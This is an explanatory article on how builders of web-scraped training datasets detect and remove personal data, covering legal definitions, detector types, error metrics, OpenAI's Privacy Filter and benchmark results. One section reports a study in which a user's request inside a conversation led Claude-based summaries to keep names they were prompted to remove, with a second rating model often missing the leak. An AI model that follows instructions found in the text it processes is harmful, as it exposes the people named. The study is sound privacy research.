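# Removing personal data from web-scraped machine-learning datasets

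## What personal data is in scraped datasets and what a filter does with it

Developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, much of it taken from the public web. Web pages contain personal information in staff lists, sports results, classified ads, forum posts about illnesses, and CVs uploaded by job seekers. Few of these people expected their page to become training material. A model can also memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them word for word. Dataset builders therefore run filters, which are programs that search the collected text for names, phone numbers and similar items and remove or disguise them.

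Scraped datasets are too large to check for personal data by hand. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten datasets that developers had used to train well-known models. C4 holds 365 million documents, and the largest, mC4-en, holds 3.9 billion documents and about 2.7 trillion words and punctuation marks. They found that personal details were common in the datasets. They also observed that builders usually document how they made a dataset but not what is in it.

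### From web page to training data

Scraped datasets usually start from a web crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, copies web pages in bulk and stores them as raw archives. Dataset builders take snapshots from these archives, extract the parts they want, then clean and publish them.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators built CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images released in April 2023. They took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted image addresses and the short descriptions that site owners attach to pictures for blind readers. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, discarded those flagged by a toxicity filter, and used a face detector to record the position of each face. After a final round of deduplication, they released a table of image addresses, captions and metadata, but not the images.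 Users run a script that downloads the images from the live web and, by default, blurs the recorded faces.

Text datasets go through much the same sequence. A program strips menus, scripts and markup from each page and keeps the running text, and further steps remove duplicates and junk. The filter for personal data runs during this cleaning, after extraction and before release. By then the layout is gone, so a phone number from a box headed "Customer service" may reach the filter as a bare line of digits.

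A filter cleans only the dataset builder's copy. The original page and the crawl archive still contain the personal data, and everyone who downloads the dataset gets whatever the filter missed. Hong and colleagues put downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets at 2.2 million. CommonPool's curators can't ensure that faces are blurred in users' copies, because users can turn off the blurring with one setting. The curators published the face positions so that the script could blur the faces, but anyone can use those positions to extract the faces.

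### What the pages contain

These lines are invented, but web pages hold plenty like them.

- A name: "Ilse Varga, 11, won the backstroke at Dunmere on Saturday."
- Contact details: "Pram for sale, hardly used. Ring Tomas on 020 7946 0123."
- Identifiers in a web address: a link to a shop that ends in `/orders/ilse-varga?user=48213&session=9f3c`.
- A secret: `db_password = "heron-42-lake"`, in a piece of code that someone pasted into a forum.
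- A sensitive fact tied to a name: "Tomas Reuter is back at work after his second stay on the psychiatric ward."

Names seem to be by far the most common kind of personal data in scraped datasets. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which names made up 97.3% of the personal items that a detector found in C4, and 96.1% in another large collection, the Pile. These percentages don't account for the kinds of item the detector overlooks.

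The part of the web address after the question mark consists of query parameters, name=value pairs that the browser passes to the site. They often carry a user number or a session token, a temporary code that keeps someone logged in. A secret need not concern a person. The password above, for example, might open a company's server. Filters often look for secrets anyway, because a leaked one does harm regardless of who owns it. The last example is the hardest for a machine because, as Minamoto and colleagues point out, the name and the sensitive fact are often far apart in a text, and a filter then has to work out whether they concern the same person. Scraped collections also contain whole documents; in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found credit card numbers, passport numbers and CVs.

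### PII and personal data

Filters look for what engineers call personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. Personal data is a broader legal term that covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Another invented line, "Dunmere's only dentist failed a breath test outside the harbour on Friday," would pass through a PII filter unchanged because it contains no name or number, but everyone in Dunmere would know who it describes. The job and the town are indirect identifiers, details that point to one person only in combination. A filter could therefore find every piece of PII in a dataset and still leave a good deal of personal data behind.

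Article 4(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", as quoted in *What is personal data?* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A person may be identified directly or indirectly, through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or features of their physical, economic or cultural identity. California's Civil Code covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that could reasonably be linked to one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), an unpassed bill to amend the section containing this definition, reprints the section, including a clause under which personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The California Attorney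 General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* gives browsing history and inferences about a person's preferences as examples, and notes that the law excludes much publicly available information. Japan's law, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), protects only living individuals. It covers information with a name, birth date or other identifier that points to a specific person, even if the information must first be easily compared with other information, as well as individual identification codes such as passport numbers. It has a separate category for sensitive information, which includes medical history, criminal record and creed.

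The European Commission has proposed an addition to the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has included in its copy of the regulation. Under the addition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A dataset builder holding millions of phone numbers without knowing whose they are might then argue that the law does not cover them. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position.

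### How a filter finds an item and what it does next

There are three types of detectors. A pattern rule matches strings in a given format, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits for a US Social Security number. Rules are fast, take little compute and work well on fixed formats. But *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of test data for PII detectors, notes that they fail on names in free text, job titles in prose and usernames in log files.

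A token classifier is a model trained to label every word or word piece in a text, for example as "person's name" or "nothing". It assigns all the labels in one pass, without generating any text. Developers commonly use token classifiers for named-entity recognition (NER), which marks the names of people, places and organisations. The filter handles neighbouring words with the same label as one item, called a span.

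A prompted language model is a general text generator that the developer instructs in ordinary words, for example to decide whether a phone number belongs to a private person or a help desk. It can use context in ways a rule cannot, but it takes far more compute per page.

In practice, builders combine detection methods. Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio uses both pattern rules and named-entity recognition (NER). *PIIBench* classifies it as rule-based, but that label is incomplete, since Presidio produced the name counts for C4 and the Pile. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of links that companies send by text message, a language model flagged links that exposed user data, and experts then checked the flagged links.

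The choice of filter for text datasets has largely depended on their size. According to Minamoto and colleagues, Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens (words or word pieces), used carefully written patterns for speed. Common Corpus used Presidio with additional custom patterns. Dolma 3 used a language model, but only on parts of the data such as PDF documents.

Once the filter flags a span of text, the builder has to choose what to do with it. Masking replaces the span with a category label, so the pram advertisement reads "Ring PERSON on PHONE_NUMBER". Replacement substitutes a made-up value of the same kind, so the sentence still reads naturally, as in "Ring Jonas on 020 7946 0588." The builder can also drop one field of a record or discard the whole page. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of fraudulent and legitimate web pages, does both, but only to the legitimate pages. It cuts the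 query parameters from their addresses and removes any page whose address contains the name of someone who is not a public figure.

A model trained on masked data also learns from the placeholders and can reproduce them in its answers. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compared models trained on data with and without Presidio masking. Masking lowered general measures of quality only a little. But on tasks that properly call for personal details, such as editing a document the user has supplied, the models trained on masked data left placeholders in their answers much more often. The paper tested fine-tuning data, the smaller set that adapts a finished model to a task, so the effect may well be a different size in a web-scale corpus.

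### Counting the errors

A filter can miss an item or remove one it should have kept, and a useful test counts the two errors separately. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 strings that look like phone numbers. Of these, 120 belong to private people. The other 880 are look-alikes, strings with the form of personal data that are not personal, such as support hotlines and ISBNs. The filter then gives this result:

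| | Private number | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 80 | 20 |
| Filter leaves it | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are personal data, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Recall is the share of all the personal data that the filter flags, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two values than to the higher. A filter that flagged all 1,000 strings would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of only 0.21.

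All of these figures depend on the test set as well as the filter, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the test set contains. If the test set had ten times as many look-alikes and the error rate stayed the same, the filter would raise 200 false alarms instead of 20. Recall would stay at 0.67, but precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.29.

Minamoto and colleagues found a drop of this sort. They trained classifiers to find texts containing information that Japanese law classes as sensitive, using a labelled set in which one text in ten was a positive example. Their best model scored above 0.95 on precision, recall and F1. They then ran it on about a million web texts that contained names, and two people each read 50 flagged texts per category. On average, one reader judged that only 47% of these texts held sensitive information about an identifiable person, and the other judged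 that 45% did. Most of the rest discussed illness, crime or disability in general. The model could recognise the topic but was much weaker at telling whether a text was about a particular person. The researchers suspect that their negative examples, which two smaller language models had agreed on, were also too easy.

Their check could measure only precision. To measure recall, someone has to read the texts the filter let through, and when personal data is rare, they have to read many pages to find a few misses.

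Builders can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. When Minamoto and colleagues flagged a text if either of two classifiers flagged it, recall rose from 0.86 for the better classifier alone to 0.91, while precision fell from 0.88 to 0.85. F1, which gives both errors equal weight, rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, but the people affected by the errors have no reason to accept that weighting.

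If the filter misses Tomas's number, the error harms Tomas. Every copy of the dataset will include the number, and he will probably never find out. Hong and colleagues make this objection to tools that let people search a dataset and ask for removal, because someone has to know that the data is there before looking for it. A wrong removal mostly harms the people who use the dataset or the model, each of them a little. For example, a chatbot cannot give the number of a help line, or a reading list has a placeholder where an ISBN should be. Occasionally it also harms the named person, as when a historian's name is removed from a review of her own book.

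Minamoto and colleagues prioritize recall because they consider missing a medical or criminal history worse than flagging harmless text. *PhreshPhish*, by contrast, leaves e-mail addresses and phone numbers in its legitimate pages, since removing them would have required distinguishing private ones from customer support lines. The harm from a false positive also depends on what the filter does after a hit. Masking a harmless string loses only that string, whereas dropping the page loses everything else its author wrote there.

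## Finding names in text

A personal name has no fixed format. "Ben Morgan" is two capitalised words, but so are "New York" and "Green Party". A list of known names helps only a little, because May, Jordan and Brown are common names with other meanings, and every list leaves people out. A filter has to use the words around a name, usually with a token classifier. One of the best documented is Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026), released on 22 April 2026. Anyone can download it, run it on a laptop and adapt it.

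### Labelling every token

OpenAI Privacy Filter turns "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." into "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS" (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026).

A program first splits the text into tokens. A rare word or unfamiliar name may become several tokens, but for brevity, each of the seven words in this example counts as one.

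The classifier then gives each token a label that combines a category with a position. B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end, and S a span of one token. Tokens outside any span get O.

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

The position letters let the filter separate neighbouring items. A staff list that has lost its layout may contain the line "Ilse Varga Tomas Reuter". If all four words had the plain label "person", the filter would treat them as one long name. With the labels B, E, B, E, it finds two names.

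Privacy Filter has eight categories: private people, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Each category has four position labels, plus the single label O shared by all of them, which makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. The model gives every token a score for each label, and a higher score means the label fits better.

### From scores to spans

The simplest method is to take the highest-scoring label for each token separately, but the resulting labels may not make sense together. Suppose the first two tokens get the following made-up scores, and all other labels score lower.

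| | B-person | E-person | S-person | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Morgan | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

"Ben" would become S-person, a complete one-word name. "Morgan" would become E-person, the end of a name that never began.

Privacy Filter avoids this by scoring whole sequences of labels and ruling out the impossible ones. After a B or I label, the next label must be I or E of the same category. After an O, E or S label, the next must be O, or a B or S of any category. These rules allow 321 of the 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible pairs of neighbouring labels. For "Ben Morgan", S followed by E has a total score of 4.5 but breaks the rules. The best valid sequence is B followed by E, which scores 4.4, compared with 3.1 for S followed by S. "Ben" scores almost the same as B and as S, but "Morgan" scores much higher as E than as S, and an E label must follow a B or I.

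In general, a sequence of labels y₁, y₂, … yₙ has the total score

s₁(y₁) + s₂(y₂) + … + sₙ(yₙ) + T(y₁, y₂) + … + T(yₙ₋₁, yₙ)

Here sₜ(y) is the model's score for label y at token t, and T is a score for the step from one label to the next. For a forbidden step, T is minus infinity. Privacy Filter also has terms for the first and last labels, since a text cannot begin in the middle of a span.

Seven tokens with 33 possible labels each allow about 42.6 billion sequences, too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for problems of this kind, works through the text from left to right. For each label k at token t, it keeps only the best sequence that ends there:

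Vₜ(k) = sₜ(k) + the largest value of Vₜ₋₁(j) + T(j, k) over all labels j

It also records which j gave the largest value. At the last token, the program picks the label with the highest total and follows the records back to the first token. This takes at most 1,089 comparisons per token and always finds the highest-scoring valid sequence.

Users can shift the balance between recall and precision by changing six numbers in T, which raise or lower the scores for staying outside a span, starting one, continuing it, closing it, or going straight from one span to the next. Suppose that "Ilse" in "ask Ilse about it" scores 1.2 for O and 0.9 for S-person. With neutral settings, the name stays in the text. A bonus of 0.5 for starting a span raises the S-person total to 1.4, and the filter masks the name. But the bonus applies throughout the text, so the filter will also mask more words that are harmless,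 such as "Rose" in the name of a pub.

### How OpenAI built the classifier

Privacy Filter began as a text generator, a smaller relative of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. OpenAI replaced the output layer, which had predicted the next token, with one that produces the 33 label scores. It also let the model use words on both sides of each token, whereas a text generator uses only the words before it. This helps with sentences like "Rose called yesterday", where the evidence that Rose is a person comes after the name. Each token draws on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, a window of 257 including the token itself.

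The model has eight layers, each with this window, so information can travel further than 128 tokens in several steps, but the model is still weak over long distances. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote conversations in which someone says that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number and gives the number only much later. Recall fell as the gap grew. They think the training data contained too few such cases, and the limited window may also play a part.

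OpenAI's filter has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. It can process 128,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel. OpenAI trained it to label personal data using public datasets and synthetic text. A model from the GPT-5 family labeled the public data that lacked labels, so the filter learned what counts as a private name partly from another language model's output.

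The "private person" category includes usernames and handles that identify someone. It excludes public figures, so the model has to find a name and, in the same step, decide whether it belongs to a public figure.

De Bourcy and colleagues also measured how much the model depends on context. They wrote three sets of about 1,200 short English examples each, one with a clue to the category before the item, one with the clue after it, and one with no clue. For names, recall was 0.994 with the clue first, 0.955 with the clue last and 0.885 without one. Precision, in the same order, was 0.912, 0.793 and 0.782. A missing clue hurt performance on phone numbers far more, but the drop for names still matters for web text, where many names stand alone in a caption or a list of results.

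### Presidio and prompted language models

Presidio uses its NER model to find names, and the model treats a senator's name the same as a schoolchild's. Users can swap this model for another, so two papers on "Presidio" may have tested different name detectors. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) used the default model from the spaCy software library, while *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) used a larger one built on the language model RoBERTa. In the example sentence, the default version would probably find "Ben Morgan" but miss "12 3rd St.", since it scored zero on street addresses in *PIIBench*.

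A prompted language model can find PII without special training. Uppala asked GPT-4o to list all the PII in each text as exact strings, then used a program to search the original text for them. A developer can add a category just by describing it. But the model can miss an item, invent one, or return a string that differs slightly from the original, which the search then won't find.

Presenting the task to models as editing a file also improved results in *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026). The models changed the document with their usual editing tools, and the researchers converted the changes into spans.

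### Scores and the tests behind them

When OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, it reported an F1 score of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a set of synthetic texts in six languages. Precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.98. These scores are calculated per token, so a filter that masks "Ben" but misses "Morgan" still gets credit for "Ben". When only exact spans count, F1 is 0.926.

OpenAI also reported a token F1 of 0.974 after correcting the dataset's labels. GPT-5.4 reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled, and classed about 10,000 of them as missing labels. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI did not change the labels on items that the filter had missed, because GPT-5.4's decisions on those matched people's only 85% of the time. The review did not cover personal data that both the labels and the filter had missed, so the true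 recall may be lower than 0.98.

The filter did much worse on the 100 synthetic documents that OpenAI bundled with it, which include tax forms, payslips, invoices and bank statements from six countries. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, measured a precision of 0.619, a recall of 0.627 and an F1 of 0.587 on these documents. (The usual formula gives an F1 of 0.62, so the published figure is probably an average over documents or categories.) Almost half of the false alarms were dates, and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses. After masking, 24.9% of the personal strings were still in the text word for word. The filter may have done better on names than the total suggests, but Sadani and Kumar do not give a separate score for them.

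Uppala compared several detectors on the same texts and counted only exact span matches as correct. One of them, GLiNER, is a family of NER models that take category names as input. The last column gives Privacy Filter's F1 for personal names alone.

| Test set | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o | Privacy Filter, names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 | 0.777 |
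| Nemotron-PII, synthetic | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 | – |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 | 0.394 |
| Gretel, financial documents | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.795 |
| SPY, medical questions | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 | 0.406 |
| SPY, legal questions | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 | 0.453 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six datasets, but its score for names ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. Even on PII-Masking-300k, Uppala's score of 0.855 is below OpenAI's 0.926 for exact spans. Uppala used a sample of 2,000 texts and may have matched the dataset's categories to the filter's differently from OpenAI.

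Part of the variation comes from disagreement about what to mask. The labels in SPY, a synthetic dataset, cover only the person who asks the question, so masking the name of a doctor the patient mentions counts as an error. Privacy Filter's recall on the medical questions was 0.818, but its precision was 0.324. After De Bourcy and colleagues trained the filter further on a tenth of SPY's training data, its token F1 on SPY rose from 0.545 to 0.962.

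*PIIBench* shows an extreme case of the same problem. It combines ten datasets and scores eight systems on 3,383 labelled items.

| System | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | rules plus a general NER model | 0.152 | 0.127 | 0.139 |
| SpanMarker BERT | Wikipedia | 0.172 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| spaCy, large English model | several kinds of text | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.087 |
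| SpanMarker mBERT | Wikipedia and news | 0.148 | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| BERT-base NER | news | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| XLM-RoBERTa NER | Wikipedia | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Piiranha | synthetic PII | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| XtremeDistil FiNER | company filings | 0.699 | 0.021 | 0.041 |

No system reached an overall F1 of 0.14, but these scores reflect the test's design more than the detectors' ability. An answer counts only if both the boundaries and the category are exactly right, so a detector can mark the right words and still get no credit. The largest category, with 873 items, consists of accounting entries such as revenue and assets. These are not personal data, and only the system trained on company filings can label them. For people, Presidio and spaCy both had an F1 of about 0.26. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the "person" category includes gender, age, height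 and eye colour, while some of the personal names from the source datasets are in a separate category called "name".

Researchers also tested Presidio on real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, in which law students had marked what to hide. It caught about 71% of the marked text. A stricter measure counted a direct identifier, such as a full name or case number, as hidden only if every mention of it was masked. Presidio hid 46% of direct identifiers by this measure. It found applicants' names but missed all the case numbers, which can be used to identify applicants directly. A general NER model hid 94%, mainly because its category for numbers caught the case numbers.

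Brynjólfsson and colleagues built a test of 200 documents, most of them based on real forms, reports and other public documents, with invented details filled in. The test's R-Score gives partial credit for partly masked items and penalises masking harmless text. A filter loses no points for leaving items unmasked if their sensitivity depends on context. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best GLiNER model 0.47, and the strongest general language models with editing tools averaged 0.71. R-Scores are not comparable with F1 scores.

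Eighty-five people also redacted parts of 48 documents. On those documents, the most common human choices scored 0.77 and the strongest language models averaged 0.81. People masked 89% of the items that the benchmark treats as always sensitive, but only 48% of those that depend on context. Some masked almost all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any, so no filter can agree with everyone on them.

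### Real names that look like something else

Tests that use mostly common names can hide a filter's failures on other names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, built a benchmark called AmBench from about 12,000 real names, each one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, medical syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers removed any name that exactly matched a known place, company or other non-human entity. For comparison, they used 200 common American first names.

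They placed each name in five short texts that made sense whether the name referred to a person or to the thing it resembles. In one, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and concludes that the culprit stayed there for a few days. GPT-4o wrote the texts, and two people checked that each made sense under both readings. This gave roughly 60,000 test cases. The researchers ran 12 language models on them, using a prompt from an existing privacy tool. They also tested Flair, a conventional NER model, and PrivateAI, a commercial product.

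The table gives recall. The simple mean counts the five kinds of name equally, while the weighted mean gives more weight to the kinds with more names. Pham and colleagues quote simple means in their text, where the best score is 0.82, for GPT-5-mini. The overall column of their results table uses the weighted mean, which is 0.86 for the same model.

| System | Place | Organisation | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | Simple mean | Weighted mean | Common names |
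|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.987 |
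| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.981 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.962 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.991 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.992 |
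| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.865 |
| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.965 |
| PrivateAI | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.995 |

Almost every system found nearly all the common names and did much worse on the ambiguous ones. Names that resemble minerals were the hardest, and GPT-4o found one in ten of them. GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 on every kind of name. Flair, an older and far smaller type of model, had a higher weighted mean than nine of the twelve language models. Llama 3.1 had the best weighted mean, but 4.5% of the names it reported were wrong, compared with less than 1% for most of the other models.

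The models often labelled people's names that resemble company names as organisations, and often omitted those that resemble mineral names. A filter that removes only the names labelled as people's would leave both kinds in the dataset. The results also varied with the text. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised at least 10% of the ambiguous names of each kind in some of the five texts but missed the same names in others.

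People find these names difficult too. Pham and colleagues showed 204 volunteers some of the names that the models often got wrong. The volunteers recognised 66% of them as people on average, ranging from 87% for names that resemble place names to 33% for names that resemble minerals, compared with 97% for common names. They also mistook 40% of the real places, companies and other non-human entities for people. These percentages can't be compared directly with the models' recall because the survey used especially hard names.

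AmBench is hard by design, so its recall figures do not predict the average miss rate on web pages. But in a dataset with billions of documents, even rare names appear many times, and a detector would miss the same people repeatedly.

Newer models do better. When Pham and colleagues added a hint to the prompt and an example much like the test cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash's weighted recall rose from 0.78 to 0.95. The higher figure is a generous estimate, because a developer would not know in advance which names cause trouble. After their paper was accepted, they tested Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash without the hint or example. Both reached a weighted recall of 0.92 to 0.93 and reported no false names.

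### When the text contains instructions

A prompted language model receives both its instructions and the text to filter as words, and it can confuse the two. Pham and colleagues tested this with Clio, a tool in which Anthropic uses its Claude models to summarise user conversations for research. Clio prompts the model to leave out names and all other proper nouns.

The researchers ran Clio's published prompts on simulated conversations in which a user asks for help rephrasing an AmBench text. In half of them, the user also asks the assistant to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo". This request applies only to the rephrasing, not the summary. The table shows the percentage of summaries that contained the name.

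| Kind of name | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Like a place | 7.24 | 29.75 |
| Like an organisation | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Like a syndrome | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Like a mineral | 11.31 | 35.42 |
| Like a bacterium | 1.03 | 24.93 |
| Simple mean of the five | 3.92 | 18.20 |
| Common names | 7.60 | 7.58 |

The request did not change how often common names leaked. The common names that leaked were mostly also place names, such as Austin and Virginia. For the ambiguous names, the average leak rate rose more than fourfold.

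In a later step, a model rates the privacy of Clio's output from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (does not). Pham and colleagues ran this check on the summaries that leaked a name because of the request. The average rating fell from 5.0 to 1.36 for common names, but only from 4.90 to 2.28 for ambiguous ones. In about 10% of the ambiguous cases, the rating did not fall at all. A second model that tends to miss the same names is therefore a weak safeguard.

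Web pages often contain instructions, such as recipes, forum rules and shared prompts. A dataset builder who filters pages with a prompted model should expect it to sometimes confuse these with its own instructions. A token classifier takes no instructions and only outputs labels, so it should not have this problem.

### Usernames and unusual spellings

Many people on the web go by usernames, which are harder to detect when they look like ordinary phrases. Pham and colleagues tested language models on more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that resemble hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog", and on the usernames of 200 very active accounts. GPT-5-mini found 37% of the phrase-like usernames and 87% of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% and 82%, and gpt-oss-20B found 19% and 62%. On the phrase-like set, 39% of the usernames Gemini reported were false. In *PIIBench*, Presidio and spaCy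 found none of the 109 usernames, because neither has a category for them.

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on text with unusual formatting. Its recall on shortened names such as "J. Lin" was 0.958, but there were only 24 examples. Mistaking other text for names was a bigger problem. When someone spelled out an e-mail address in the phonetic alphabet, the filter took words such as "charlie" and "oscar" for people, and precision on these texts was 0.273. When line breaks split a profile link, the filter missed the link and marked two fragments of it as names.

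Lower-case text is a likely weak point, because capital letters help identify names in English and people often leave them out in forums and comments. De Bourcy and colleagues tested nine kinds of unusual formatting but not lower case, so the model card doesn't show how often Privacy Filter would miss a name written like "ilse varga".

### Other languages and scripts

On PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter's span F1 is similar in all six languages, from 0.914 in Dutch to 0.934 in English. On synthetic texts that OpenAI generated in 13 other languages, F1 ranged from 0.758 in Hausa to 0.933 in Portuguese. The scores in both tests combine all eight categories.

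Uppala tested the filter on names alone, using MultiCoNER, a collection of news and encyclopaedic text. The scores were far lower.

| Language | OpenAI's synthetic tests, all categories | MultiCoNER, names only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.934 | 0.397 |
| German | 0.926 | 0.318 |
| French | 0.927 | 0.252 |
| Spanish | 0.933 | 0.20 |
| Portuguese | 0.933 | 0.07 |
| Italian | 0.921 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 0.886 | 0.268 |
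| Bengali | 0.863 | 0.198 |
| Chinese | 0.917 | 0.138 |

Persian, which is written in Arabic script, scored 0.038 and Ukrainian 0.027. The scores may be low overall because encyclopaedias mostly cover public figures, whose names OpenAI trained the filter to leave in. Uppala instead attributes the low scores to the change in the type of text. Neither explanation accounts for the differences between languages, unless some of the texts contain many more public figures than others.

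One possible cause is that the tokenizer breaks words in some scripts into more pieces, which makes names harder to recognise. Uppala counted the tokens per word and found no clear pattern. Persian averaged 1.65 tokens per word, close to the 1.40 of English, yet scored almost zero. Bengali averaged 2.42, more than any other script tested, and scored better than Chinese. Gaps in the training data are therefore the most plausible cause, but OpenAI has not published how much text in each language it used.

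OpenAI's own results also show lower recall in other languages than in English when the examples are very short. With a clue before the item, recall was 0.956 in English and between 0.715 and 0.821 in the other 11 languages. The size of this gap is uncertain, because elsewhere the model card gives an English recall of 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 examples.

Builders can improve on this with a little labelled text. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2020, on 100 labelled customer-support messages in each of three languages. Its F1 was higher than Privacy Filter's in German (0.828 against 0.601), French (0.756 against 0.620) and Spanish (0.760 against 0.645). The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa somewhat, because Uppala counted overlapping spans as correct for it but required exact matches from Privacy Filter. All the messages came from one dataset, and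 Uppala did not test the method on PII in non-Latin scripts.

### Whose names filters miss

Names differ between ethnic groups, so a filter that misses unusual names may protect some groups less than others. Mansfield and colleagues measured this in 2022 for Amazon Comprehend, Google's Data Loss Prevention and Presidio by inserting thousands of names into 32 sentences from real customer-service conversations.

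The names came from three American sources: mortgage applications, New York City birth records and the members of Congress. For the mortgage and birth data, which contain only first names, the researchers assigned a name to a group if more than 75% of people with that name reported belonging to the group. The mortgage figures below compare names of similar frequency, so that rarity alone does not explain a difference. The table shows the percentage of names that each product missed.

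| Source and group | Number of names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages: Asian and Pacific Islander | 441 | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Mortgages: White | 1,000 | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| New York births: Asian and Pacific Islander | 165 | 21.3 | 43.6 | 22.0 |
| New York births: Black | 226 | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
| New York births: Hispanic | 389 | 20.1 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| New York births: White | 592 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
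| Congress, full names: Asian and Pacific Islander | 16 | 23.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Congress, full names: Black | 56 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Congress, full names: Hispanic | 48 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Congress, full names: White or other | 419 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

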